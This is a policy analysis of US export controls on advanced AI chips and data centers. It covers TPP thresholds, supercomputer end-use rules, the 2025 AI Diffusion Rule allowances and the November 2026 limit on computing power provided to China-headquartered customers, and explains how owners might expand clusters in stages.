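MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. AI systems spend most of their computing time on this step. Manufacturers count it as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. Bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied, or of the longer one if they differ. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their results.

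Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specifications. That figure already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the exporter only has to multiply it by the bit length to get the rating, which is 989 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers, the bit length halves but the chip performs about twice as many operations per second, so the rating hardly changes. If different bit lengths give different ratings, the highest one counts.

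Brochures often give a speed twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Exporters ignore that figure under the notes to the entry, which appears in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The entry has these limits for processors:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
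|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Morrison Foerster's list of the November 2026 changes shows no change to these figures. The H200 is rated at more than three times the first limit. For data-center chips in paragraph b, an exporter may be able to notify BIS under License Exception NAC instead of applying for a license, much as exporters gave advance notice of computer sales from 1998 to 2001. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those on gaming cards, are exempt from both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800.

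### Why performance density matters

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimeters. The H200 has about 814 square millimeters of this silicon, so its performance density is about 19.4.

BIS added this measure in October 2023 because, under a limit on TPP alone, a manufacturer could divide one powerful chip into several weaker ones and sell them together. For example, it could divide an 800-square-millimeter chip with a TPP of 6,400 into four 200-square-millimeter chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, far below the 4,800 threshold. Paragraph a.2 still covers all four because their performance density is 8. But if the manufacturer divided the same chip into five, each would have a TPP of 1,280, which is too low for any paragraph to cover, whatever the performance density.

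The same limits determine how powerful an uncontrolled data-center chip can be. A chip with 800 square millimeters of advanced silicon must have a TPP below 2,400, and one with 500 or less must stay below 1,600. Nvidia designed its H20 for Chinese customers with a TPP of 2,368, using as much silicon as the H200. To stay under the limit, it had to give up about 85 percent of the H200's rated performance.

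### Chips inside computers, and the memory beside them

A single controlled chip brings a whole server under entry 4A090, so one commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt such computers unless the buyer was using them to evade the control on the chip. BIS refused because buyers could then get controlled chips by ordering them inside a larger product. The entry applies only to general-purpose computers, so a DNA sequencer that contains a controlled chip is still classified as a sequencer.

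BIS also said that when an owner adds a card with a listed chip to an existing computer, it would consider even "inserting a card in a slot" to be development or production of the controlled computer. This matters for technical help, because the technology required to take a computer past the chip limits has its own entry on the control list. It also means that a server that was uncontrolled when it arrived in Shanghai can become a 4A090 computer when its owner installs the card. Selling the server to another company in China may then need an American license.

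In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory to entry 3A090, as paragraph c. This memory consists of stacked chips in the same package as the processor. It supplies data much faster than ordinary memory modules, and without it an AI processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. The BIS rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) sets the limit at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack that delivers 800 gigabytes per second from a package of 110 square millimeters reaches about 7.3. Every high-bandwidth stack in production at the time exceeded the limit, while ordinary memory chips did not. Much as with processors, BIS measured density because a chip designer could otherwise have avoided the limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

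Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory only when it ships separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged it with a processor, the rules for the finished chip apply. An owner generally cannot add this memory to a processor that is already in a server, so the paragraph has little direct effect on upgrades. It is meant to slow production of AI chips in China, which BIS said relied on imported memory. Chinese owners can expand their computers with those chips without US permission, so expansion becomes harder if Chinese manufacturers can make fewer of them.

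### Ordinary parts for a supercomputer

The control in section 744.23 of the regulations affects upgrades most directly. It requires a license for many ordinary chips, boards and computers, including parts far below the limits in 3A090, if the exporter knows they are for a supercomputer in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

KPMG (2022) quotes the definition of a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. (A petaflop is a thousand teraflops.) A hall 80 feet square and 6.5 feet high has that volume. Unlike with APP, exporters add up the capacity of all the networked servers in a system that fits inside the space.

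The February 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* lists the parts covered, including chips from entry 3A991, computers and boards from entries 4A003 and 4A994, and some encryption products. Entry 3A991 has a very low threshold. In 2022 it included chips that perform 8 trillion operations per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes*. At 8 bits, such a chip would have a TPP of 64, about one seventy-fifth of the main limit for AI chips.

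Suppose a research institute in China has a 120-petaflop machine in a hall of 30,000 cubic feet. It orders 40 ordinary server processors, classified under 3A991, from a distributor in Texas. A commercial customer in China could normally buy the same processors without a license, but the distributor knows that the institute wants to install them on boards for its machine.

1. The processors are on the list of covered parts.
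2. The machine is in China and exceeds 100 petaflops within the stated volume.
3. The rule covers parts that someone will incorporate into equipment for a supercomputer, as well as parts used to install, operate, maintain or repair one.
4. The distributor knows where the processors are going, so it needs a license.

No license exception applies, not even the one for replacement parts, so the institute would need a license even to replace a failed old processor with an identical one. BIS would normally presume denial. It would review the application case by case if a foreign company made an equivalent processor that this rule did not cover. It would presume approval if the institute belonged to a company headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries.

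Under this rule, the distributor could send the same 40 processors without a license if the institute's machine had a capacity of 60 petaflops and the order left it well below 100.

An upgrade can also turn a smaller machine into a supercomputer. An institute with a 95-petaflop system could add 100 processors of 60 teraflops each and reach 101 petaflops. The distributor would probably need a license for all 100, because section 744.23 also covers the development and production of a supercomputer. In this respect the rule works like the older practice of reviewing the finished system, but it can apply to parts that need no license for most other customers.

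A control on computers also depends on what the exporter knows. A company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that a Chinese operator could sign a statement that its computer was not a supercomputer, then quietly expand it past the threshold with other suppliers' parts. Exporters might then need new statements from every computer installation in China, whatever its size. The distributor in Texas has the same difficulty as the dealers who supplied processor boards in 2004, although its customer now has to hide a much larger machine.

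An owner could also work around the definition of a supercomputer. Read literally, it would not cover two halls of 60 petaflops each if they were far enough apart that no space of 41,600 cubic feet contained 100 petaflops. Chips that handle only 16-bit or shorter numbers don't count toward the definition's performance thresholds, though they can be very good at AI work. The rule also leaves out parts without a control-list entry, which would include most cables, racks and cooling equipment. BIS was stricter about factories that make the most advanced chips, for which the same section covers any item under American jurisdiction.

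Large AI installations can meet the definition of a supercomputer even if nobody planned to build one. Nvidia rates the H200 at 67 teraflops on 64-bit numbers, so about 1,500 of them, or fewer than 190 eight-chip servers, reach 100 petaflops. A Chinese company that lawfully built a cluster of this size could then need licenses for ordinary server processors as well.

### Why empty slots stop mattering

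The earlier policies all require someone to account for computing power that has not been installed yet. If the processor itself needs a license, officials can ignore the empty slots. A buyer can order a server with 64 slots and four AI cards, but any card added later needs the same license as the first four.

Splitting an order among several dealers, which could help a buyer under the 2004 rules, does not help with listed AI chips either. Every dealer needs a license for the first chip it sends to China, whether or not it knows about the other orders.

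The chip control also covers listed chips that add nothing to a computer's APP because they cannot do 64-bit arithmetic or are in a separate server. A university that buys an expandable server for ordinary work and never adds a listed chip does not have to apply for a license under 3A090 or 4A090.

Chip controls depend on an accurate rating for each chip. Chip factories often make processors designed by other companies and may not know how fast the processors will run. In January 2025 BIS told these factories to presume that certain advanced chips exceed the limit. An approved designer can overcome the presumption by certifying the chip's performance. In some cases, a factory or packaging company can overcome it by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some designers, depending on where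 they or their parent companies are based.

### What owners can still add

An owner can build a large system from chips that are each below the limit. Seven H20s have a slightly higher combined TPP than one H200, as do ten chips rated at 1,599 each. Supporters of the control can answer that expanding this way is expensive. The seven H20s use about four times as much electricity as the H200, take up seven places in the servers instead of one, and have to exchange more data with each other. A government with enough money and electricity might still do it, so the control raises the price of a large cluster but doesn't limit its size.

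TPP also doesn't measure memory speed, which makes some of these chips valuable. The H20's memory was nearly as fast as the H200's, and a chip running a finished AI model often spends more time fetching data than calculating. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to get a license for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or link speeds. Officials can impose such requirements without waiting to change the regulations, but only after they notice that a chip matters, and by then customers may have installed many of them.

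Gaming cards are another route. A card with a TPP of 4,700 is exempt from 3A090 no matter how dense its chip is, as long as the manufacturer did not design or market it for data centers. The exemption spares ordinary consumers and shops a lot of licensing. But a company can put gaming cards in a server, and three or four of them have about the same total TPP as an H200.

Network equipment can make the chips already in a cluster more useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not classify routers and switches as computers, so entry 4A090 does not apply to them even if they contain a chip that meets its limits. Some fall under other entries because of their encryption functions. Section 744.23 can require a license for some of this equipment if it is for a supercomputer, but not for a switch that serves only the owner's office network. BIS expects exporters to determine which network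 their equipment will serve. The main argument for controlling chips despite this gap is that links cannot raise a cluster's performance beyond the combined peak of its chips, so if chips are scarce, better links only recover performance that the owner was losing.

Owners can also still add ordinary memory modules. BIS could lower the limit for high-bandwidth memory to include them, but then it would have to control parts that go into nearly every office computer.

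A new limit does not remove chips that are already installed. The October 2023 limits took effect on November 17 of that year, and Chinese companies kept the chips they had lawfully bought before then. They can connect these older chips to each other or to new ones below the limit. Buyers also rush to order before a control begins. BIS defended the lack of a long transition period in 2022 by saying that six months' notice would have given Chinese companies time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

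The rules still apply to older chips in some ways. A Chinese company that sells its older chips to another company in China may need an American license, even though the chips do not cross a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security also decided in December 2024 that software keys for using a piece of hardware come under controls corresponding to those on the hardware. If the hardware needed no license when it shipped but needs one now, a new key needs one too. An owner whose system depends on a key that the supplier renews every year could therefore lose the use of the system, but only if the supplier is willing to refuse the renewal. Hardware that doesn't need new keys is unaffected.

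Some keys not only allow access but also switch on functions that were dormant when the product shipped. This can turn an uncontrolled item into a controlled one without anyone sending new hardware. BIS left its existing policies on these keys in place, and those policies differ between categories of the control list.

### Licensing for China in 2026

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny licenses to export advanced data-center chips to China. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15 replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit accounts for memory speed, which TPP does not measure. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, as does AMD's MI325X.

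If a company in China already has a cluster of 1,000 H200s, its options for expanding depend on where the additional chips come from as well as how fast they are.

| Addition to the cluster | Licensing policy after January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 500 H200s exported from the United States | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| 500 H200s from a dealer in Singapore | Presumption of denial |
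| 500 H200s from another company in China | Presumption of denial |
| 500 chips with a TPP above 21,000 | Presumption of denial |

In the 1990s, owners of half-full servers could expand them with secondhand hardware. The rules in the second and third rows make that kind of expansion harder. Transferring an H200 to a new owner inside China now requires a license that BIS expects to refuse, though this requirement may be hard to enforce there.

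Even the first row has conditions that make a staged expansion uncertain. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity they need. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The buyer cannot be a military user or give one remote access.

China's total purchases of a given chip, measured by TPP, also cannot exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If American customers have received 600,000 H200s, all buyers in China together can have 300,000. The ceiling rises while the chip sells well in the United States and stops rising when American customers move on to a newer model. A company in China that plans to expand its cluster in three years may then find that other buyers have used up the allowance. It would do better to buy the whole cluster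 at once, whereas the old computer limits encouraged buying in stages.

The limit of 21,000 restricts upgrades as well as expansion. The company can keep adding H200s as long as BIS approves them, because the rule sets no maximum for a single cluster. But if it applies to replace its H200s with Nvidia's main Blackwell data-center chips, which are well above the limit, BIS will presume denial. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year, but one application can cover thousands of chips.

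The number of approvals therefore matters as much as the limit on each chip. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues compared two policies for 2026. They estimated that if the United States exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any, it would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China that year. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a proposed export version of Blackwell, it would gain less than four times as much. These are estimates of demand and supply under assumed policies, and the B30A is not the chip that BIS chose to allow. But they show why a control on chips cannot by itself determine how much computing power China gets, which also depends on how many licenses officials grant.

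Chinese companies can also expand outside China. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that advanced chips need a license if the user's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the user is. Officials had disagreed about whether this was already clear, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). In May 2025 the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had reorganized the license requirements, and some suppliers took this to mean they could sell to Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore. BIS says the requirement has applied continuously since November 2023.

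A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company that began building a cluster during that period needs a license for any further chips, and BIS presumes denial for companies with a parent in China, even if the chips are H200s. If BIS is right about the earlier requirement, the first chips were also exported without a required license, and the subsidiary cannot use the exception for replacement parts when one of them fails.

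Under the rule of November 19, 2026, a locally owned Malaysian company that lawfully installed 500 AI chips in 2025 also needs a license to add another 500. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule's main purpose is to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. To do this, BIS added a test based on the total computing power that a data center provides to companies headquartered in China.

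## The case for limiting total computing power at a site

A licensing officer who would refuse a single order of 1,000 H200s for a cluster can still approve 500 in March and 500 more in September. Supporters of a limit on total computing power want officials to judge the combined total. Each buyer or site would have an allowance and every chip would use up part of it, so an owner would gain nothing by buying in stages.

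Whether a limit on total computing power suits a government depends on which dangers it wants to prevent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, distinguished two. Military and intelligence services in countries of concern could benefit from even a few advanced chips, so the government kept its control on every chip going there. Elsewhere, the main worry was the training of the most advanced AI models, which takes very large clusters. On this view, making a Polish hospital apply for a license for 50 chips wastes time because the hospital is harmless, but a Polish cluster of 100,000 chips is a concern even if its owner bought them 50 at a time.

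Total processing performance (TPP) suits a limit on a site's total computing power because the ratings of separate chips can be added together. An owner who replaces old chips with the same number of faster ones uses more of the site's allowance.

### The allowances of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement for the most powerful AI chips to the whole world, partly because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls. It then eased the requirement for most destinations.

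| Group | Examples | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close partners | Japan, Germany, Taiwan, United Kingdom | Generally no license for local companies that certified how they would use the chips |
| Most other countries | Poland, India, Brazil, Malaysia | An exception for small buyers, then licenses up to a national allocation |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia | The existing strict rules |

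Commentators often called these groups tiers, but they do not match the computer tiers of License Exception APP. Poland, for example, is in Tier 1 for ordinary computers but was in the middle group for AI chips.

Each country in the middle group, whether India or Luxembourg, had the same default allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, enough for almost 50,000 H200s. A government could get a higher allocation by giving the United States certain assurances, but the regulations listed no countries that had done so. Exports counted against the allocations from January 13, 2025, although exporters did not have to comply with the rule until May 15. A country whose companies rushed to buy in those four months would therefore have had less of its allocation left.

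Data centers that agreed to strict security measures could get much more computing power by becoming "validated end users". The Bureau of Industry and Security hoped that tight national allocations would encourage companies to apply for this status.

The exception for small buyers, License Exception LPP, is the part that most resembles an upgrade allowance. In the 2025 text on the website of the Bureau of Industry and Security, it permitted exports of up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year to a single "ultimate consignee", the company that would own the chips. An H200 has a TPP of 15,824:

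26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 = 1,699.95

The company could thus receive 1,699 H200s a year without a license. Exporters had to notify the government when they used the exception. This would have helped with the three dealers in 2004, because officials could have used the notices to add up all their orders.

The exception also dealt with owners who buy chips for someone else to operate. An owner headquartered in one of the partner countries could count the chips against the operator's allowance instead of its own. For example, a French cloud company could install 1,000 H200s for a Polish bank to run and count them against the bank's allowance, without reducing its own.

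None of these limits ever restricted anyone. In May 2025, the month exporters were due to begin complying, the government announced that it would rescind the rule, and it never enforced it. The provisions stayed in the regulations until the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded them on November 19, 2026. There is therefore no record of how many buyers would have used the small-buyer exception each year, or of how many would have tried to get around it by setting up a second company.

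### Yearly allowances and final size

A calendar-year allowance limits how fast a cluster grows but not how large it becomes. If a company buys as many H200s as the exception permits every year and keeps them all running, it has the following totals:

| After | H200s installed | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,699 | 26.9 million |
| 3 years | 5,097 | 80.7 million |
| 5 years | 8,495 | 134.4 million |
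| 10 years | 16,990 | 268.8 million |

The company could get to the second year's total within weeks by taking one delivery in December and the next in January.

Officials described the yearly quantity as well below what it takes to train the most advanced models. That is accurate for the first year. The rule set the threshold for an advanced model at 10²⁶ training operations. A year's quantity of 1,699 H200s performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its rated peak and would need 689 days to reach that threshold. In practice it would take much longer, since training runs usually achieve half the peak or less. After ten years of purchases, though, the cluster could reach the threshold in about 69 days at peak.

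Supporters of a yearly allowance can reasonably reply that the most advanced models will keep improving over the ten years. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, leading developers were increasing the scale of their models several-fold each year. Even if the largest clusters only doubled annually, they would be 512 times as large in the tenth year as in the first, while the company's would be ten times as large. Many of its chips would also have failed by then. So the allowance would keep a small buyer behind the leaders, but not below any fixed level of capability. Whether that matters depends on whether the danger lies in having the best model or in having one good enough to help with a weapon.

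The allowance limits the total computing power the company can buy each year, however fast the chips are. If the company switched to chips with a TPP of 40,000, it could buy 672 a year instead of 1,699.

The rule limited the national total less consistently, because orders under the small-buyer exception did not count toward the country's allocation. Thirty small buyers, each using a single year's allowance, could together have added 807 million TPP, more than the allocation for all three years. Officials accepted this because they were concerned about large clusters, and each buyer would have had only 1,699 chips, rather than all thirty sharing a cluster of about 51,000. But officials would have had to make sure that the thirty companies really were separate.

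To limit the final size of a cluster, officials have to count the computing power in use at a given time rather than the amount delivered during the year. The rule that replaced the AI Diffusion Rule takes this approach for a narrower set of users.

### The limit of November 2026

Before November 19, 2026, a Japanese company could buy any number of H200s, install them in Osaka and rent them to a company in Beijing. If the Beijing company had bought the same chips for its own data center in Osaka, the exporter would have needed a license for even one chip. Section 744.24 of the regulations now also limits such rentals.

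An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced AI chips, or servers and boards containing them, will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to covered customers. Covered customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States. The requirement also applies to re-exports, transfers within a country, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that it does not cover high-bandwidth memory shipped separately.

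Access through an intermediary also counts. If the Osaka company rents its chips to a Singapore reseller that serves customers in Beijing, the company is still providing computing power to the Beijing customers, so it has to find out who its customers' customers are and who owns them.

The requirement also has no minimum for American content. American export rules normally don't cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. This requirement covers a server that a Taiwanese company assembled around American AI chips, however little of the server's value the chips account for.

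Officials decide applications case by case. The policy is stricter for Chinese-owned companies that want to buy their own chips abroad, whose applications face a presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It reasoned that a Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips in Osaka as well as on its own chips in Shanghai, and can use the model for the same purposes. The bureau listed these as better weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. It set the limit by total computing power to cover data centers large enough to train or run advanced models without restricting smaller services.

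### Seven hundred chips and eight hundred

The limit applies to the computing power that covered customers receive, so a small data center can exceed it while a huge one stays below it.

| Arrangement, using H200s | Chips serving covered customers | TPP provided to them | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips in Osaka, 700 of them for covered customers | 700 | 11,076,800 | No |
| The same building, with 58 more chips for covered customers | 758 | 11,994,592 | No |
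| The same building, with one more | 759 | 12,010,416 | Yes |
| A building with only 800 chips, all for covered customers | 800 | 12,659,200 | Yes |
| Two linked data centers with 400 such chips each | 800 | 12,659,200 | Yes |
| Two unconnected data centers with 400 such chips each | 400 at each site | 6,329,600 at each site | No |

H200s usually come in servers of eight. An operator that rents out whole servers can therefore give covered customers at most 94 servers, or 752 chips.

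The operator can provide fewer chips to covered customers under the limit if the chips are faster. If it replaces 500 H200s that serve those customers with 500 chips rated at 40,000 TPP each, the total rises from 7.9 million to 20 million TPP. The limit would allow no more than 300 of the newer chips for those customers.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by buying chips in stages, because the total includes chips from earlier orders. An operator with 700 H200s for covered customers that orders 100 more for them needs a license for the 100, just as a Tier 3 owner in 2004 needed one for the boards that took a computer past 190,000 MTOPS. Officials in 2004 licensed only the addition, but under section 744.24 the operator also needs permission to use the first 700 chips in a service that now exceeds the limit.

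The rule also appears to affect additions for other customers. Its literal wording requires a license for any advanced chip that the exporter knows will be used in a data center above the limit, even if the chip would serve only a Japanese bank. An operator with 9,000 chips for Japanese customers and 800 for covered ones might need approval for every expansion. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they provide to the two kinds of customer. An operator that moved all its covered customers to one site could expand its other sites freely, if the sites did not count as linked.

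The calculation matters less for new purchases in Malaysia and the four other countries that the same rule added to the chip control, because locally owned operators there need a license anyway.

### Expansion without a shipment

Section 744.24 can also apply when no hardware is shipped, whereas every other policy on upgrades takes effect when somebody sends a part. If the Osaka operator has 700 H200s for covered customers and 9,300 for everyone else, it can exceed the limit by ending a Japanese customer's contract for 100 chips and renting them to a company in Beijing.

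The regulations make this possible by treating some changes of use as transfers within a country. The owner or operator needs a license before providing covered customers with more than the limit, even if the chips arrived years ago for a permitted purpose. A company that bought the Osaka data center from its first owner would have the same obligation, even if it took no part in the original sale of the chips.

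Limiting total computing power at a site closes a gap in hardware controls, which cannot stop a cloud company from expanding a small service for Chinese customers into a large one in an afternoon by changing which accounts can use which machines. It also shifts the burden of compliance from the chip supplier to the operator. The supplier can ask about planned customers at the time of sale, but only the operator knows who is using the chips three years later.

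The limit doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems of any size used by online shops and social media companies, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers less of a threat to national security than advanced AI models. A Chinese retailer, for example, can rent 5,000 H200s in Osaka to choose which products its shoppers see. But the same chips could train a model overnight, so the operator would have to know what its customer was running as well as who the customer was.

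### Data centers already in operation

Some data centers were already providing covered customers with more than 12 million TPP when the rule took effect. They may seek a license to continue, but they must receive it, not just apply for it, within 90 days (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions".

The quoted phrase leaves the penalty vague. Operators could read it as a threat to cut off future chips, which would matter mainly to companies that planned to expand. Continuing without a license may also be a violation in itself, as it would be for a data center that crossed the limit after November 19.

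Earlier in the year, officials had been more patient with data centers that might hold chips exported without a required license. In its May 31 guidance on Chinese-owned companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require bona fide operators to stop using or servicing their chips.

The main objection to the 90-day deadline is that it changes the law for investments that companies have already made. Previously, operators could rely on the government's 2009 and 2014 opinions that remote access was not an export. An operator that borrowed money in 2025 to build a data center for a Chinese tenant may have five years of repayments left but only three months to get permission to keep the tenant.

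Parekh (2026), in *AI*, makes a political version of the argument. Parekh argues that the large data centers in Malaysia that supply Chinese companies with computing power resulted mostly from a system the US government had chosen for good reasons.

Officials answer that the rule restricts only what operators do from now on and lets them apply for permission to continue, which is milder than ordering them to stop at once. They also argue that exempting existing services would have let the largest ones keep their Chinese customers indefinitely while newer competitors could not take any on. The second argument is stronger, because a permanent exemption would have protected the data centers that prompted the rule.

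A stronger complaint is that the rule, according to Morrison Foerster, also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that applies for a license has to describe its service to officials who may believe it was unlawful from the start. Some operators could decide that ending the service is safer than applying, which officials may prefer anyway.

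### Disputes over what to count

The limit of 12 million TPP applies to the rate of computing and does not by itself account for how long the chips are used. A customer with 758 H200s for a year can do about fifty times as much computing as a customer with 800 for a week, yet only the second is above the limit. Cloud companies also move chips between customers by the hour. An operator that rents 1,500 chips to Japanese offices by day and to a Beijing laboratory by night could argue for counting all of them, half of them, or something in between.

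A limit on the total number of operations would restrict training more directly, because that number largely determines how big a model a developer can train. But officials would need usage records from every operator to apply it. With a limit on capacity, an operator can tell from its contracts whether it needs a license before the computing takes place.

It is also unclear whose computing power counts toward the total. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H200s each would together receive 15.8 million TPP, which is above the limit, but each would receive less than 1.6 million. Adding all the customers together is the safer reading for an operator and fits the word "aggregate", but it means that ten small firms with no interest in advanced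 AI can together put a data center over the limit.

Even the full 12 million is small compared with what training the largest models requires. At peak speed, 758 H200s would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Critics can therefore argue that the limit is too low for the government's stated purpose, but that purpose also includes running finished models, which takes far less computing power than training them.

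Section 744.24 counts "linked data centers" together, however far apart they are. These are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they operate as one. The supercomputer rule, by contrast, counts only machines within a fixed volume.

For a cloud company, that could mean most of what it owns. Large providers connect their data centers so that one can take over work from another. A company that served covered customers with 20 H200s at each of 40 connected sites would provide them with the same 12.7 million TPP as the building with 800 chips. But long-distance connections are slower than the links inside a data center, so those 800 chips would be much worse at training a model together than 800 in the same hall. Counting them equally makes more sense if the customer is running a finished model, since each site can then answer requests separately.

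A limit on each site doesn't necessarily limit a customer's total computing power. A company in Beijing could rent 700 H200s from each of ten operators and have 7,000 chips, with a combined TPP more than nine times the limit, while every operator stayed below it. If the customer connected the ten groups itself, the data centers might count as linked, but the operators might not know. This is the same problem as with the three dealers, except that the operators rent out chips instead of selling them. Officials could solve it by giving each customer a single worldwide allowance, which would require operators to report their customers to a common register. The limit on each site still hinders such a customer, because ten groups of 700 chips in different buildings are much less useful than 7,000 in one.

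Chips in American data centers do not count toward the total, because a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Congress or the government could change this. Until then, a company in Beijing may have no legal limit on the AI chips it uses in Texas, even if it can rent no more than 758 H200s at a site in Osaka.

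### What the limit costs

Officials used their authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public has until January 19, 2027 to respond. Existing data centers will then have 29 days before they need a license, so even a successful objection to how the rule counts chips or links sites may come too late for them.

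The Bureau of Industry and Security, whose staff will have to answer questions about counting, says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said this was unprecedented in their experience (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The first effects came quickly. Nanos and colleagues wrote on December 4, citing press reports, that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries in the rule. Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research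 firm's estimate that companies had delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule.

Not all of these effects come from limiting the total. The halted shipments probably result more from the new license requirement for chips going to those countries, which applies even to operators with no Chinese customers. The attempts to sell chips are better evidence of the effects of section 744.24, because they involve operators that already have the hardware and would need permission to keep serving their tenants. Delayed contracts may also go ahead later, once the operator has a license or a different customer.

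Officials tried to limit the burden by exempting recommender systems and services below 12 million TPP. Suppliers can also complete shipments that were already on their way on November 19 if they do so by December 21 and meet certain conditions. But an operator still has to trace its customers' ownership to know that it is below the limit. This takes a few inquiries for a company that rents to a few large tenants, but one that sells computing time online may have to check thousands of small customers, many of which could have a parent company that is hard to identify.

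The rule may also move Chinese companies' computing rather than reduce it. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them overseas. That would fit the limit, since a developer can run a finished model on several unconnected sites of 700 chips but would struggle to train a large one on them. Training would then happen on clusters in China, where American officials can limit how many chips they license for export but not how many a Chinese owner installs.

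## Whether a system expanded in stages matches one bought whole

An officer who adds up ratings assumes that 500 H200s bought in March and 500 bought in September perform the same as 1,000 bought together. If the later chips add much less than their rating, owners gain less by expanding in stages than the ratings suggest. Officials might then do better to control the links that let old and new parts work together.

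A large system usually gets less work out of each processor than a small one, whether it was bought whole or in stages. Buying in stages is a handicap only if it adds to this loss, as it can when the parts differ in age, stand in different buildings or communicate over slower links.

### Why extra processors bring less and less

Some steps in a calculation have to wait for earlier ones, so extra processors cannot speed them up. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed of N processors compared with one when a fraction s of the task cannot be divided:

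Speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Suppose 5 percent of a simulation on the Chinese university's server cannot be divided among processors. The table compares larger versions of the server with the original four-processor version.

| Processors | Rating | Speed on the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | 4.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 64 | 15.1 times | 4.4 times |

Even an unlimited number of processors would not make the simulation six times as fast as it was on four. But a server bought with all 64 processors would be no faster than one expanded to 64, so Amdahl's law limits both equally. The law also assumes a fixed task. People with a bigger machine often take on a bigger problem, such as a weather forecast on a finer grid, and the work that cannot be divided among processors may then be a smaller share of the total.

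Processors also lose time exchanging results, and the loss is larger for programs that calculate little between exchanges. Memory is a separate limit. Goodman and colleagues cite a NASA study in which slightly more than half of a set of test programs needed more memory than any available workstation had, so faster processors would not have helped. In shared-memory servers, new processors also compete with the old ones for access to the same memory.

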